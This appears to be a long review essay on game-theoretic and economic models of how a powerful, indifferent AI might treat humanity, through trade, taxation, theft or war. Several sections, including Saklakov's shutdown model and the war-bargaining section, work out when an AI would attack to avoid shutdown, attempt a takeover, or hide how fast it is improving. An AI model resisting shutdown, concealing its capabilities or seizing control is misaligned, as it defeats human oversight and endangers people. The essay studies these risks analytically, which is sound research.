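People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about whether AIs will care even slightly about humans. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Soares, estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could remove almost all of the threat humanity poses to it with much less than a trillionth of its resources. For humanity today, a trillionth comes to about 100 dollars a year, and most societies spend far more than that on things they care about only a little. When so few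 resources are at stake, the commenter argues, tiny preferences for or against human survival matter more than the resources do. In the essay itself, Soares agrees that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them, as people kept some horses after horses stopped being economically useful. But he thinks that nobody knows how to make an AI care like this, and that it might use our atoms for something it likes better. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers an outcome between these two, in which AIs care just enough to let humans live well on meagre resources but never give them back control of the future.

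### Weak enough to ignore

Matthew Barnett argues that the shift in power that would make humans easy to harm would also make harming them pointless. While humans still control most of the physical world, an AI that attacked them would risk severe retaliation. Once AIs run the economy, humans could no longer retaliate effectively, but they would no longer be in the way either. Barnett compares them to today's hunter-gatherers, who are almost never in anyone's way. That would change if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, because people who disliked their policies would then have a reason to oppose them.

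Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, supports the claim about the early period. He argues that an AI has less motive to start a conflict it might lose, as in the basic model.

Barnett's argument about the later period is weaker. He is right that an AI has less reason to remove humans as opponents once they have little influence, but it could still harm them to get what they own, just as people clear forests for land without having any quarrel with the animals. In the basic model, human weakness lowers qr, the expected loss from retaliation, but not the value of what humans own.

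Barnett anticipates the comparison with animals and answers that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate, trade and make agreements, and that they might enhance themselves enough to keep up with AIs. Being able to negotiate makes agreements easier to reach, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to offer more than it would lose by taking what it wants. Enhancement would help more, because it would make humans stronger.

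Even a little remaining opposition from humans might give an AI a reason to kill them. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) suggests that even for an AI with no dislike of humans, wiping them out might take fewer resources than containing them, just as executing a criminal takes fewer resources than jailing one. This depends on how much trouble humans could still cause and what resources the AI would need to prevent it.

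Barnett grants that AIs might one day extort concessions from humans. But he expects AIs to create so much wealth that humans will still end up better off than if AIs had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement. However, the amount of wealth doesn't determine who gets it. If AIs care nothing for humans and can act together, they could all gain by agreeing to divide up human property.

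### Promises made while still weak

Humans might try to strike a deal before an AI becomes too strong to stop. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a young AI that is indifferent to humans and that humans could still shut down. Humans let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future that humans would think wonderful. Once it has grown, nobody can punish it for breaking the promise, and keeping the promise would use resources it wants for other things. Humans can see this in advance, so they have no reason to believe the promise. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later.

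People sometimes keep promises even when they have nothing more to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to our evolutionary history. A good reputation helps people who deal with each other repeatedly, but the benefits are distant, and a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than a mind that keeps its word only when its reputation is at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI training will produce the same general distaste.

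They also consider an AI that would gain from being trustworthy. Suppose a reckless rival is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and this AI. The AI now has a strong reason to make a deal with humans, and perhaps it can bind itself to keep it. Humans still couldn't tell whether it had done so, or whether it was lying or wrong about how it would think later.

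Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for 8,000 dollars when a working car is worth 10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing. Buying makes sense only if the car has at least an 80 per cent chance of working. But if the dealers can tell that you know nothing about cars, they will bring out the broken ones, while buyers who can recognise a good car give them a reason to be honest.

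In principle, very capable agents could solve this problem by examining each other's code. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, designed FairBot, a program that examines another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if written in different programming languages. Humans can't examine an AI in this way, let alone the superintelligence it might become.

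The argument is strongest for an AI that places no value on keeping its word. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if companies have trained them to talk like honourable people, but they expect this to stop as the AI matures. They note that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. They may be right, but the size of the promise matters. If every unit of resources is equally useful to the AI, valuing honesty at just over 0.000001 on the earlier scale would be enough for it to keep a promise to leave humans a millionth of them. To keep a promise to hand over a tenth, it would have to value honesty at more than 0.1. Humans relying on the AI's honesty therefore have a better chance if they ask for little.

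Barnett is more optimistic about honesty in general. He thinks people mostly avoid cheating because societies have made it a losing strategy, and that rational AIs facing similar problems would adopt similar norms. His critics reply that these norms are stable because nearly everyone feels bound by them, including the police officers and judges who enforce them. They argue that AIs without that feeling would follow a rule only when someone could force them to, and that humans could not force a much stronger AI.

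## Models of open conflict between AI and humans

Before any AI is strong enough to ignore retaliation, there may be a period when humans can still shut AIs down and AIs can already seriously harm humans. During this period, either side might gain by striking first, whereas in the basic model only the strong agent could take from the other.

### The attack game

Salib and Goldstein model this period as a game between "humans" and "AIs", each of which can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or otherwise stopping them from pursuing their goals, and AIs attack by stopping humans from pursuing theirs. Both sides have reason to make any attack as crushing as they can. For example, an AI that killed only the chief executive who tried to switch it off would soon face a much larger group of humans.

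In each cell, the first number is the humans' payoff.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma between the neighbouring farmers, each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so both attack and each receives a payoff of 1,000.

Only the order of the numbers matters, and it depends on some assumptions about war: a successful attacker gets the resources the loser would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources and destroys more when both sides fight, and striking first is better than having to defend.

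Salib and Goldstein think humans would want to attack AIs because of how AI companies operate. Under current law, a company owns the AI it builds and may delete it. An AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth much less to it than one with an 80 per cent overlap, so the company will want to replace the first with the second. The company gets the benefit, but everyone bears the risk that the AI will fight back. This is a good reason to expect companies to attack AIs, but a weaker reason to accept the assumption in the table that humanity as a whole does better by attacking.

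Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein also consider a law that would forbid shutting AIs down but let humans make them work mostly for human goals. Suppose an obedient AI gets 1,500 under this law and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get by attacking, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so neither side starts a war. However, the AI's 1,500 comes out of the 5,000 that humans would get from a one-sided attack. If such an attack yielded only 3,999, giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would leave humans with less than 3,000, and no version of the law would work. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law later, and the AIs could foresee this.

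### Many small contracts

A contract between humans and AIs not to fight would be unenforceable, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs own property, make ordinary contracts and sue. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Courts can enforce a deal of this size, so both sides keep it.

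In the model, each contract is worth 3 to each side. That is much less than 5,000, but trade can go on indefinitely and an attack ends it. After 1,667 contracts, each side has earned 5,001. The game then changes as follows.

| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000 each |

A side that expects the other to keep trading now does better by trading too.

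This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only for very patient players. Trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.99, trade is worth at most 300, however long it continues. The basic model gives the same threshold with c = 3, t = 5,000 and v = 0.

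A discount factor of 0.9994 per round requires more patience the longer a round lasts. If the two sides make one contract a day, it equals about 0.8 a year, and even a fairly impatient AI would keep trading. If they make one contract a year, the AI would have to care about payoffs many centuries away.

The model also sets the attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. An AI that has made 4,500 from trade would gain only 500 by attacking. It seems more likely that an attacker would keep its earnings. In that case past trade does not reduce the gain from attacking, and the AI has reason to hold back only as long as it expects future trade to be worth more than an attack.

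Salib and Goldstein cite research on people as evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade may have changed how these people felt about the other side as well as what they stood to lose from conflict. An AI might respond only to what it stood to lose.

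Contracts keep the peace only with an AI that war would harm and trade would benefit. A high-power AI could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself, before they could even destroy their own resources out of spite, and it could do everything it wanted without their help. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation with such an AI is impossible, so they set this case aside. They expect AIs to have reasons to trade until they are very close to that level of power, mainly because of comparative advantage, which the next section examines.

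They also recognise that trade could make a moderate-power AI rich enough to become a high-power one. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight. Humans could also try to keep some leverage with a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if there were an attack. This might harm AIs greatly and humans much less, because most everyday computing runs on more traditional hardware.

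### When shutdown is the threat

Saklakov models the decision of a single AI that humans might shut down. The AI receives a payoff of 1 in every round that it keeps running, and in each round humans shut it down permanently with probability s. It can instead take over, which reduces its payoff by k once and removes the shutdown risk forever. The AI compares the value of taking over with the value of not taking over.

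- Cooperating: 1/(1 − δ(1 − s))
- Taking over: δ/(1 − δ) − k

For a cooperating AI, the risk of shutdown has the same effect as a lower discount factor δ. With δ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk per round, cooperating is worth about 50 rounds of reward and taking over is worth 99 minus the cost, so the AI gains by taking over if the cost is below 48.75 rounds. With δ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, it gains only if the cost is below about 3.7 rounds. With δ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk, it loses by taking over even if the cost is zero, because it would give up this round's reward to protect later rewards that it values much less.

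In this model takeover always succeeds. If it could fail and leave the AI with nothing, an AI with δ = 0.99 facing a 1 per cent risk of shutdown would need a chance of success of at least 50.25/99, or about 51 per cent, for an attempt to be worthwhile. This assumes that the attempt itself uses up no reward. If it used up 10 rounds of reward whether or not it succeeded, the AI would need a chance of about 61 per cent. The table shows how the required chance varies with the risk of shutdown when the attempt uses up no reward.

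| Risk of shutdown per round | Value of cooperating at δ = 0.99 | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 51% |
| 5% | 17 | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

In Saklakov's model, an AI that expects humans to leave it alone will attempt a takeover only if it is almost certain to win, while one that expects them to shut it down soon will try even if it is likely to fail. This is partly because the model assumes the AI gains only safety from a takeover. An AI with an insatiable goal would also gain the resources humans had been using, so a promise not to shut it down would do less to deter it.

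Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If the AI would lose by taking over, mutual trust can be an equilibrium. If it would lose nothing, humans who know this will shut it down, and an AI that expects them to has no reason not to attempt a takeover. Saklakov keeps the risk of shutdown fixed but notes that the AI's incentive to take over could grow if it expected an imminent shutdown. By the table's figures, an AI with a one-in-ten chance of success would have no reason to attack when the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent, but would have one if human suspicion raised that risk to 10 per cent.

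The AI in Saklakov's model either takes over at once or never does, because its chances don't improve with time. An AI that is becoming more capable may do better to wait. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of success now, with δ = 0.99, a 1 per cent risk of shutdown and no cost. Waiting one round is better if its chance next round will be above about 60.2 per cent. So if a fast-improving AI stayed peaceful for a long time, humans would learn little about whether it planned to attack.

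### Why two sides fight when a deal would be better for both

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some deal that both prefer to fighting. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell studied why sides sometimes fail to reach one. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies their work to AIs with roughly human-level power.

Suppose humans and an AI are dividing 100 units of resources. War would destroy 20 of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 from war, so both prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. In general, if the AI wins with probability w and war destroys a fraction d of the resources, both sides prefer peace whenever the AI's share is between w(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − w)(1 − d). The gap between these limits is always d.

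One obstacle is private information. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 from war, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both. They could try to correct each other's estimates, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

Goldstein expects this to be a particular problem between humans and AIs because they have never fought a war with each other and AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test, for example, does not translate into a chance of winning a war. Humans may also be overconfident because they think of AIs as tools that will never resist. Goldstein notes that two sides can find something hard to estimate without disagreeing about it, but he thinks humans and AIs will disagree because they may analyse the same evidence in very different ways.

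The other obstacle is a commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides know everything relevant. Suppose there are 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but the AI will have a 90 per cent chance next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of both years' resources, and the winner would keep the rest. Without discounting, humans can expect 0.9 × 160 = 144 units from attacking now.

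If humans wait, the AI can expect 72 units from a war next year, so it will leave them at most 28. Even if the AI gives them all 100 units this year, they end up with at most 128, which is less than they expect from attacking now, so they attack. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave humans 100 units this year and 50 next year, because the AI would keep the other 50 next year and can expect only 16 from a war now. The AI would be willing to promise this, but next year it would have no reason to give humans more than 28.

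Humans might have reason to attack even if they would probably lose. Suppose there are 100 units to divide every year, δ = 0.99, and humans' chance of winning is 40 per cent now but only 5 per cent from next year on. Attacking now is worth 0.4 × 80 × 100 = 3,200. Waiting is worth at most 100 this year and 24 in each later year, or 2,476 in total. However, this comparison assumes that humans care only about the expected number of units. They may well prefer a guaranteed 24 a year to a 60 per cent chance of losing everything.

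This situation is usually called the Thucydides trap, after the historian's view that Sparta went to war because it feared the growing power of Athens. Goldstein also mentions Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Fearon argued that when power shifts gradually, the two sides may be able to keep adjusting their bargain and avoid war. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in AI capabilities, including those that could come from AIs improving AIs. He recommends capping the growth of these capabilities and measuring them better.

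Better measurement would reduce disagreement about who would win, but it could also show humans that their advantage is about to disappear, which is when they have most reason to attack. An AI that expects to gain by waiting therefore has a reason to hide how fast it is improving.

Some bargains between an AI and humans would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, as do humans who let an AI improve itself. Even a compromise on either question gives one side an advantage it can use to demand more.

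A war might also be hard to limit once it had begun. Human enemies often observe limits without a formal agreement, such as stopping at a coastline or sparing each other's cities. Goldstein, drawing on Schelling, argues that such limits work best when both sides have the same kinds of things to lose. AIs may have no cities, territory or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests making the two sides somewhat more alike in this respect, for example by giving AIs their own territory in a place like Antarctica.

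### Can a rising power prove that it will hold back?

The commitment problem would disappear if the rising side could prove that it would not use its future power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could prove this to rival states that expect AI to give it an overwhelming advantage. They discuss conflict between governments, but an AI trying to reassure humans would have much the same difficulties.

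Patell and Guest explain why a state can't show that it is peaceful by making a large sacrifice. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a peaceful state and 100 to an aggressive one, which plans to dominate its rivals later. The aggressive state will make any sacrifice that the peaceful one would, so rivals can't use the sacrifice to tell them apart.

A penalty that a state suffers only if it breaks its word is more promising. A public promise carries such a penalty, because breaking it damages the state's reputation. But a state that had become dominant might no longer care what others thought, and its own voters might not mind a broken promise that benefited them. Patell and Guest see more potential in escrow, where a state hands over assets that it gets back only if it shows restraint. The assets would have to be worth more than everything the state could gain by dominating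 its rivals, which might be enormous.

Even a sincere promise not to attack may not reassure a state's rivals, because governments change and power can change the people who hold it. The surest remedy would be for the state to make itself unable to attack, for instance by building only AIs that refuse to help. But nobody yet knows how to make AIs refuse reliably, and rivals would also need to know that no secret data centre was running a different system.

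Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals doubt that AI can provide an overwhelming advantage, that the United States will get it, or that it would last. Several partial measures together might then be enough to prevent an attack, because they only have to make attacking look less attractive than waiting.

Years of good behaviour would not show that an AI is peaceful, because an aggressive AI would behave well too, since it would give up little compared with what it could gain later. Escrow would work only if someone the AI could never overpower held the assets. Further training could also change an AI's goals, much as an election can change a government's.

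### If the game is assurance or chicken

Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. Their contracts turn it into an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt, in which either side might still attack out of fear that the other will. If trade is worth 5,001 to each side, a side does better by attacking once it sees more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other will attack. That threshold rises to 50 per cent if trade is worth 6,000, and to 83 per cent if it is worth 10,000. Trade that is only slightly better than conquest would therefore give very little protection against mistrust.

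To reduce mistrust, Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs rights early, while humans could still dominate them easily. They think this would show that humans were sincere, because humans would be giving up profits. But Patell and Guest's objection to expensive gestures applies here too, because humans who planned to revoke the rights later would also benefit if AIs trusted them in the meantime.

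In a game of *chicken*, mutual attack is the worst outcome for both sides. The name comes from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose mutual attack gives each side −1,000 instead of 1,000 and the other payoffs stay the same. A side that expects an attack now does better by giving in, so there are two equilibria in which one side attacks and the other yields. Each side would like to be the first to commit to attacking, as Schelling's work on threats would suggest. Better communication could make matters worse by making such commitments easier to announce.

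In a war with humans, an AI that cares only about a goal it can't pursue once it is off may have little reason to give in, because giving in would mean shutdown. To give it a reason, the war would have to threaten something else it valued, such as other copies of itself or work it had already done. Humans might have more reason to give in than the AI if they would survive under its control.

The game also changes as the AI becomes stronger. Suppose it would get 4,000 from a war in which both sides attacked, while humans would still get −1,000. Attacking is then the AI's best move whatever humans do, and humans do better by giving in than by fighting. So the AI gets its 5,000 without a war, as in the basic model.

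## Models of theft, taxation and trade under a dominant AI

An AI that could win without a fight would still have to decide how much to take. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) studies this decision in four games between humans and an AI that gives no weight to their welfare. The AI wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. Humans have fewer ways to resist in the later games, but Thompson argues that even in the last one they can avoid losing everything.

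### When humans can punish the AI or leave it

In the first game, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can punish it, for example by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, second best if it trades, and worst if it steals and humans punish it. Humans do best if the AI trades. If it steals, they lose H by doing nothing, or C by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI.

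The game is solved from its last move, where humans punish a theft only if C, their cost of punishing the AI, is less than H, the value of the stolen goods to them. If the zinc is worth 50 to them and punishment costs them 20, they will punish, so the AI buys the zinc. If punishment costs them 80, they won't, so the AI steals it, however much the punishment would have hurt it. When punishment costs 20 whatever the size of the theft, the AI can get away with stealing anything worth less than 20 to humans. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. However, his game ends after one theft, and humans who expected many small thefts might have reason to punish the first one at a loss.

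In the second game, the AI can evade or undo any punishment, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas, and humans can move some of their zinc production to one of them. The local AI can now steal everything, trade, or "skim", which means taking little enough that humans stay. Its payoffs per round are:

- S for stealing everything;
- T for skimming;
- s for what it can still take after humans have moved production away;
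- E for trading.

Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E. Humans rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as trade, staying with an AI that skims, moving to a rival, and staying with an AI that takes everything. If the AI ever steals everything, they move to the rival permanently. This threat is credible because they lose less under the rival than by staying. A patient enough AI therefore skims, and it needs to be as patient as in the third game.

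Competition between AIs makes the local AI take less from humans, but it still pays them nothing, because skimming always gives it more than trading does. Competition helps only if humans can move to a rival that would take less than everything. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc or be kinder. If the AIs agreed to take everything, moving would not help.

### A captive population and a patient ruler

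In the third game, humans cannot leave and have no choices to make. Thompson's reason for hope comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson asked why most people in the territory of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, seem to have preferred him to roving bandits, even though he taxed them heavily and kept much of the money.

A roving bandit takes everything he can carry because he gains nothing from what he leaves behind, so his victims have little reason to produce more. A "stationary bandit", who has a monopoly on theft in one place, collects more over time by taking only part of what people produce, because they go on producing if they can keep the rest. He also has reason to protect them from other thieves and to pay for anything that raises their output enough. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters his cattle, in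 contrast to a wolf that preys on elk, though ranchers also raise cattle for slaughter.

Thompson's AI can trade, steal everything or tax, and again S > T > s > E. T is now what it collects each round in tax. After a theft it gets only s, because people who expect to lose everything produce less. This is the basic model with T in place of c, S in place of t and s in place of v, so taxing every round is at least as good as stealing everything if

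δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, taxing is worth at least as much as stealing when δ is at least 4/8, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and stealing is worth 28. At δ = 0.2, taxing is worth 7.5 and stealing is worth 10.5, so the AI takes everything at once.

The AI's patience protects humans here because v is below c. But c now stands for taxation, which is still exploitation because the AI could have paid for the zinc. If trading is worth 1 a round to the AI, trading forever at δ = 0.9 is worth only 10, and no amount of patience would make trading its best choice. In the third game, then, the AI exploits humans either way, and only the severity differs.

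How much a self-interested ruler leaves people with depends on how they respond to taxes. According to Olson, such a ruler raises the tax rate until a further increase would shrink output enough to reduce his revenue. Suppose people produce 100 units when untaxed and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. The ruler collects the most at a rate of 50 per cent, at which people produce 50 units and keep 25. But if they would still produce 100 units as long as they could keep the 10 they need to live, he would take 90.

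An AI that could watch every worker and force them to work might be closer to the second case. Thompson accepts that the third game also describes slavery. He argues that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that let it extract more from them, and that it would have no reason for pointless cruelty. By the same reasoning, it would stop looking after anyone whose work no longer covered their upkeep.

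Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Olson's analysis of rulers suggests that a long potential lifespan isn't enough. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, which is why Olson thinks subjects can sincerely wish their king a long life. An AI that expected its developers or a rival to replace it soon might have as little reason to wait as a king about to lose his throne, even if its code could last for centuries.

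Thompson also suggests that an AI might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule, because people who trusted it would produce more. Olson doubts such promises, because no court can enforce them against an absolute ruler and he knows of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property. This is the commitment problem again, although here the ruler would benefit from being believed.

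*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximising business, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. A paperclip maximiser may fit Olson's theory better than they did, because more zinc always serves its goal. An AI that cared more about removing every possible threat might destroy its own tax base.

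### Goods that do not exist yet

In the fourth game, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. Thompson borrows a solution from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of trade in west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns, and the villagers could rarely fight them off or go elsewhere.

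The villagers kept few goods in stock and had caravans pay in advance. A caravan couldn't steal rubber that was still in the forest, but it could pay for rubber and come back to collect it months or years later. Once a village owed it goods, the caravan also had reason to keep the villagers alive and protect them from other caravans.

In Thompson's version, humans move first, producing either a surplus of zinc or just enough for their own needs. The AI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. In this illustration, the first number in each cell is the humans' payoff.

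| | AI steals | AI trades | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans produce a surplus** | −5, 10 | 5, 6 | 3, 3 |
| **Humans produce only what they need** | −1, 2 | 5, 6δ | 1, 3 |

If humans produce a surplus, the AI steals it and humans get −5. If they produce only what they need, there is little to steal, and the AI can trade only by paying in advance and waiting for the zinc. Waiting reduces the value of the trade to the AI from 6 to 6δ. The AI pays in advance only if 6δ is at least the 3 it gets by ignoring humans, so δ must be at least 0.5. A less patient AI ignores humans, who then get 1. Humans therefore do better by producing only what they need, however patient the AI is.

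The AI also has to expect humans to deliver what they owe in return for its advance. In the model they do, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have. Leeson cites a trader who seized ten men and ten goats from a chief who had failed to pay. But the model's payoffs leave out the work that humans would avoid by keeping the advance and producing nothing. If the payoffs included that work, humans would deliver only if they preferred doing it to suffering the AI's retaliation.

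Thompson calls the fourth game the bleakest of the four, yet a patient AI pays humans in that game and only taxes them in the third. This is because humans can decide how much to produce in the fourth game but make no decisions in the third. Their leverage comes from being able to withhold work, and they would lose it if the AI could force them to work.

The value of trade also changes between the two games. In the third, Thompson ranks it below what the AI could steal from people who produce little, but in the fourth he ranks it above that. If trade were worth 1 to the AI instead of the 6 in the table, the AI would never pay in advance, however patient it was.

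In Leeson's history, villagers could use this strategy to protect rubber by leaving it in the forest, but they could not hide their cattle or themselves in the same way. References to credit are rare in the first half of the century, when caravans mainly wanted slaves, and common in the second half, when they mainly wanted ivory, rubber and wax. Villages whose wealth was in slaves and livestock remained exposed to impatient traders. They partly made up for this by charging patient traders a tribute for permission to trade.

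An AI that wanted scientific research from humans would need them to keep working, because it couldn't steal discoveries that nobody had made yet. But land, power stations and the metal in buildings already exist, so humans could not protect them by refusing to work. A paperclip maximiser would probably want these resources most.

Caravans paid in things like cloth, tobacco and alcohol, which the villagers used up before the traders returned, but if an AI paid in land or computers, it could take them back. The AI might not pay much in any case. Leeson expects a caravan with no competitors to pay barely more than villagers could get by keeping to themselves. In the table, a payment that low would give humans a little over 1 instead of 5.

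### Comparative advantage

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is impatient. But his last three games also assume that humans keep producing something the AI wants and can't get more easily some other way. Suppose that in the third game the AI could take everything, cover the land with its own machines and get 7 a round from them, which puts s above T. At δ = 0.9, stealing is then worth 73 and taxing 60, and more patience would widen the gap. The AI's independence, meaning how much of its output it could still produce without humans, therefore matters more than its patience.

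Thompson defends his assumption in a footnote, arguing that even an AI that was better than humans at making zinc might leave the job to them, because it could use its computing power for something more valuable, such as designing tiny machines. He is appealing to *comparative advantage*, which a producer has in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would. The table shows what an AI-run machine and a human could each make in an hour.

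| | Chips | or zinc | Chips given up per unit of zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine** | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| **Human** | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The machine makes both chips and zinc faster than the human does, but the human gives up fewer chips to make each unit of zinc. Suppose they trade one chip for one unit of zinc. In an hour, the human can make 5 units of zinc and trade them for 5 chips, instead of making only 1 chip. The machine spends three minutes making those 5 chips instead of six minutes making the zinc, so both gain from the trade.

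The AI would pay at most 10 chips for the zinc, since that is what the machine could make in those six minutes, so the human can earn at most 10 chips an hour. But the human also needs land and energy to live. Suppose the land and energy that keep the human alive for an hour could instead run the machine for twelve minutes, long enough to make 10 units of zinc. The AI would then get twice as much zinc by taking the land and energy as by employing the human, even if the human worked for nothing.

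Now suppose the machine becomes ten times as productive at making both goods. The human still gives up fewer chips to make zinc than the machine does, and the highest possible wage is still 10 chips. But the land and energy that keep the human alive could now produce 200 chips. Comparative advantage determines who should make what while both producers exist, but a worker's output can still be worth less than the resources the worker uses.

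Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no use for human resources. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might harm humans as a side effect, for instance through pollution, and that humans could pay it to stop. But they could pay it only if they had something it wanted, which is hard to reconcile with its self-sufficiency. If it wanted their land, it would have a reason to steal it.

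### Would there be enough to sell?

Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) makes the best-known case for optimism. In its example, an hour-long appointment with a human doctor is worth 200 dollars. An AI could provide one worth 1,000 dollars, but the same computing power would produce 2,000 dollars of value in electrical engineering. It is therefore better for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, which produces 2,200 dollars of value in total.

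This depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to humans, and Smith thinks computing power is such a limit. Critics objected that computing would become extremely cheap. He replied that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for AI, so using it as a doctor would still mean giving up something better.

Smith makes an exception for energy, which both humans and AI need. If the owners of AI could always turn more energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or food. He thinks this is unlikely, because chip factories have other bottlenecks and most governments would step in. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he said it could be read as an argument for limiting how much land and energy data centres may use.

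Those limits need a government that can enforce them, and the original essay assumes that humans own the AI. A dominant AI could ignore the limits and keep whatever it produced. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people who are already secure from it, but does not provide that security.

Some economists expect problems even without theft. Restrepo finds in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that once computers can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Matthew Barnett, who is fairly optimistic about avoiding conflict with AIs, argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that wages could fall below what people need to survive.

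The cost of replacing people is already falling quickly in some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a task that costs 20 dollars today would cost less than a cent in three years. Mining zinc may get cheaper much more slowly, because it also takes robots and machinery. Smith's reply about new uses for AI still applies, but those uses could also push up the price of the land and energy that people need.

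*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) considers work that humans might keep, such as checking what AI agents produce and setting their goals, but treats even these advantages as provisional. Both kinds of work are valuable largely because people want AI to serve human purposes. An AI that already had its own goal, such as making paperclips, would not need a human to give it one.

Yudkowsky's objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) starts from his calculation that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. For a superintelligence that could capture all of that output, leaving Earth its sunlight would be like Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, giving someone $77. Humans hoping to buy the sunlight would be like someone trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if the cookie were worth that much to him, he wouldn't pay $77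 if he could get one for less elsewhere.

Yudkowsky accepts comparative advantage and gives an example in which two countries make hot dogs and buns. Trade cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But he points out that the calculation depends on both countries' workers continuing to exist. A superintelligence could probably use Earth's sunlight to make more of what it values than humans could. He mentions horses after the arrival of cars as workers whose labour no longer covered the cost of keeping them.

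His argument is strong against the idea that trade alone would protect humans from an AI with no use for them. It is weaker for the period before the AI can build everything it needs, because human work might still be worth more to the AI than the resources humans use.

Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, questions another common comparison, that a much stronger AI wouldn't trade with humans just as humans don't trade with ants. Ants could clean pipes, chase pests out of crops and repair things in places that people can't reach. She estimates that a million ants would work for about 5 dollars' worth of food a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. AIs can talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't stop them from trading with humans.

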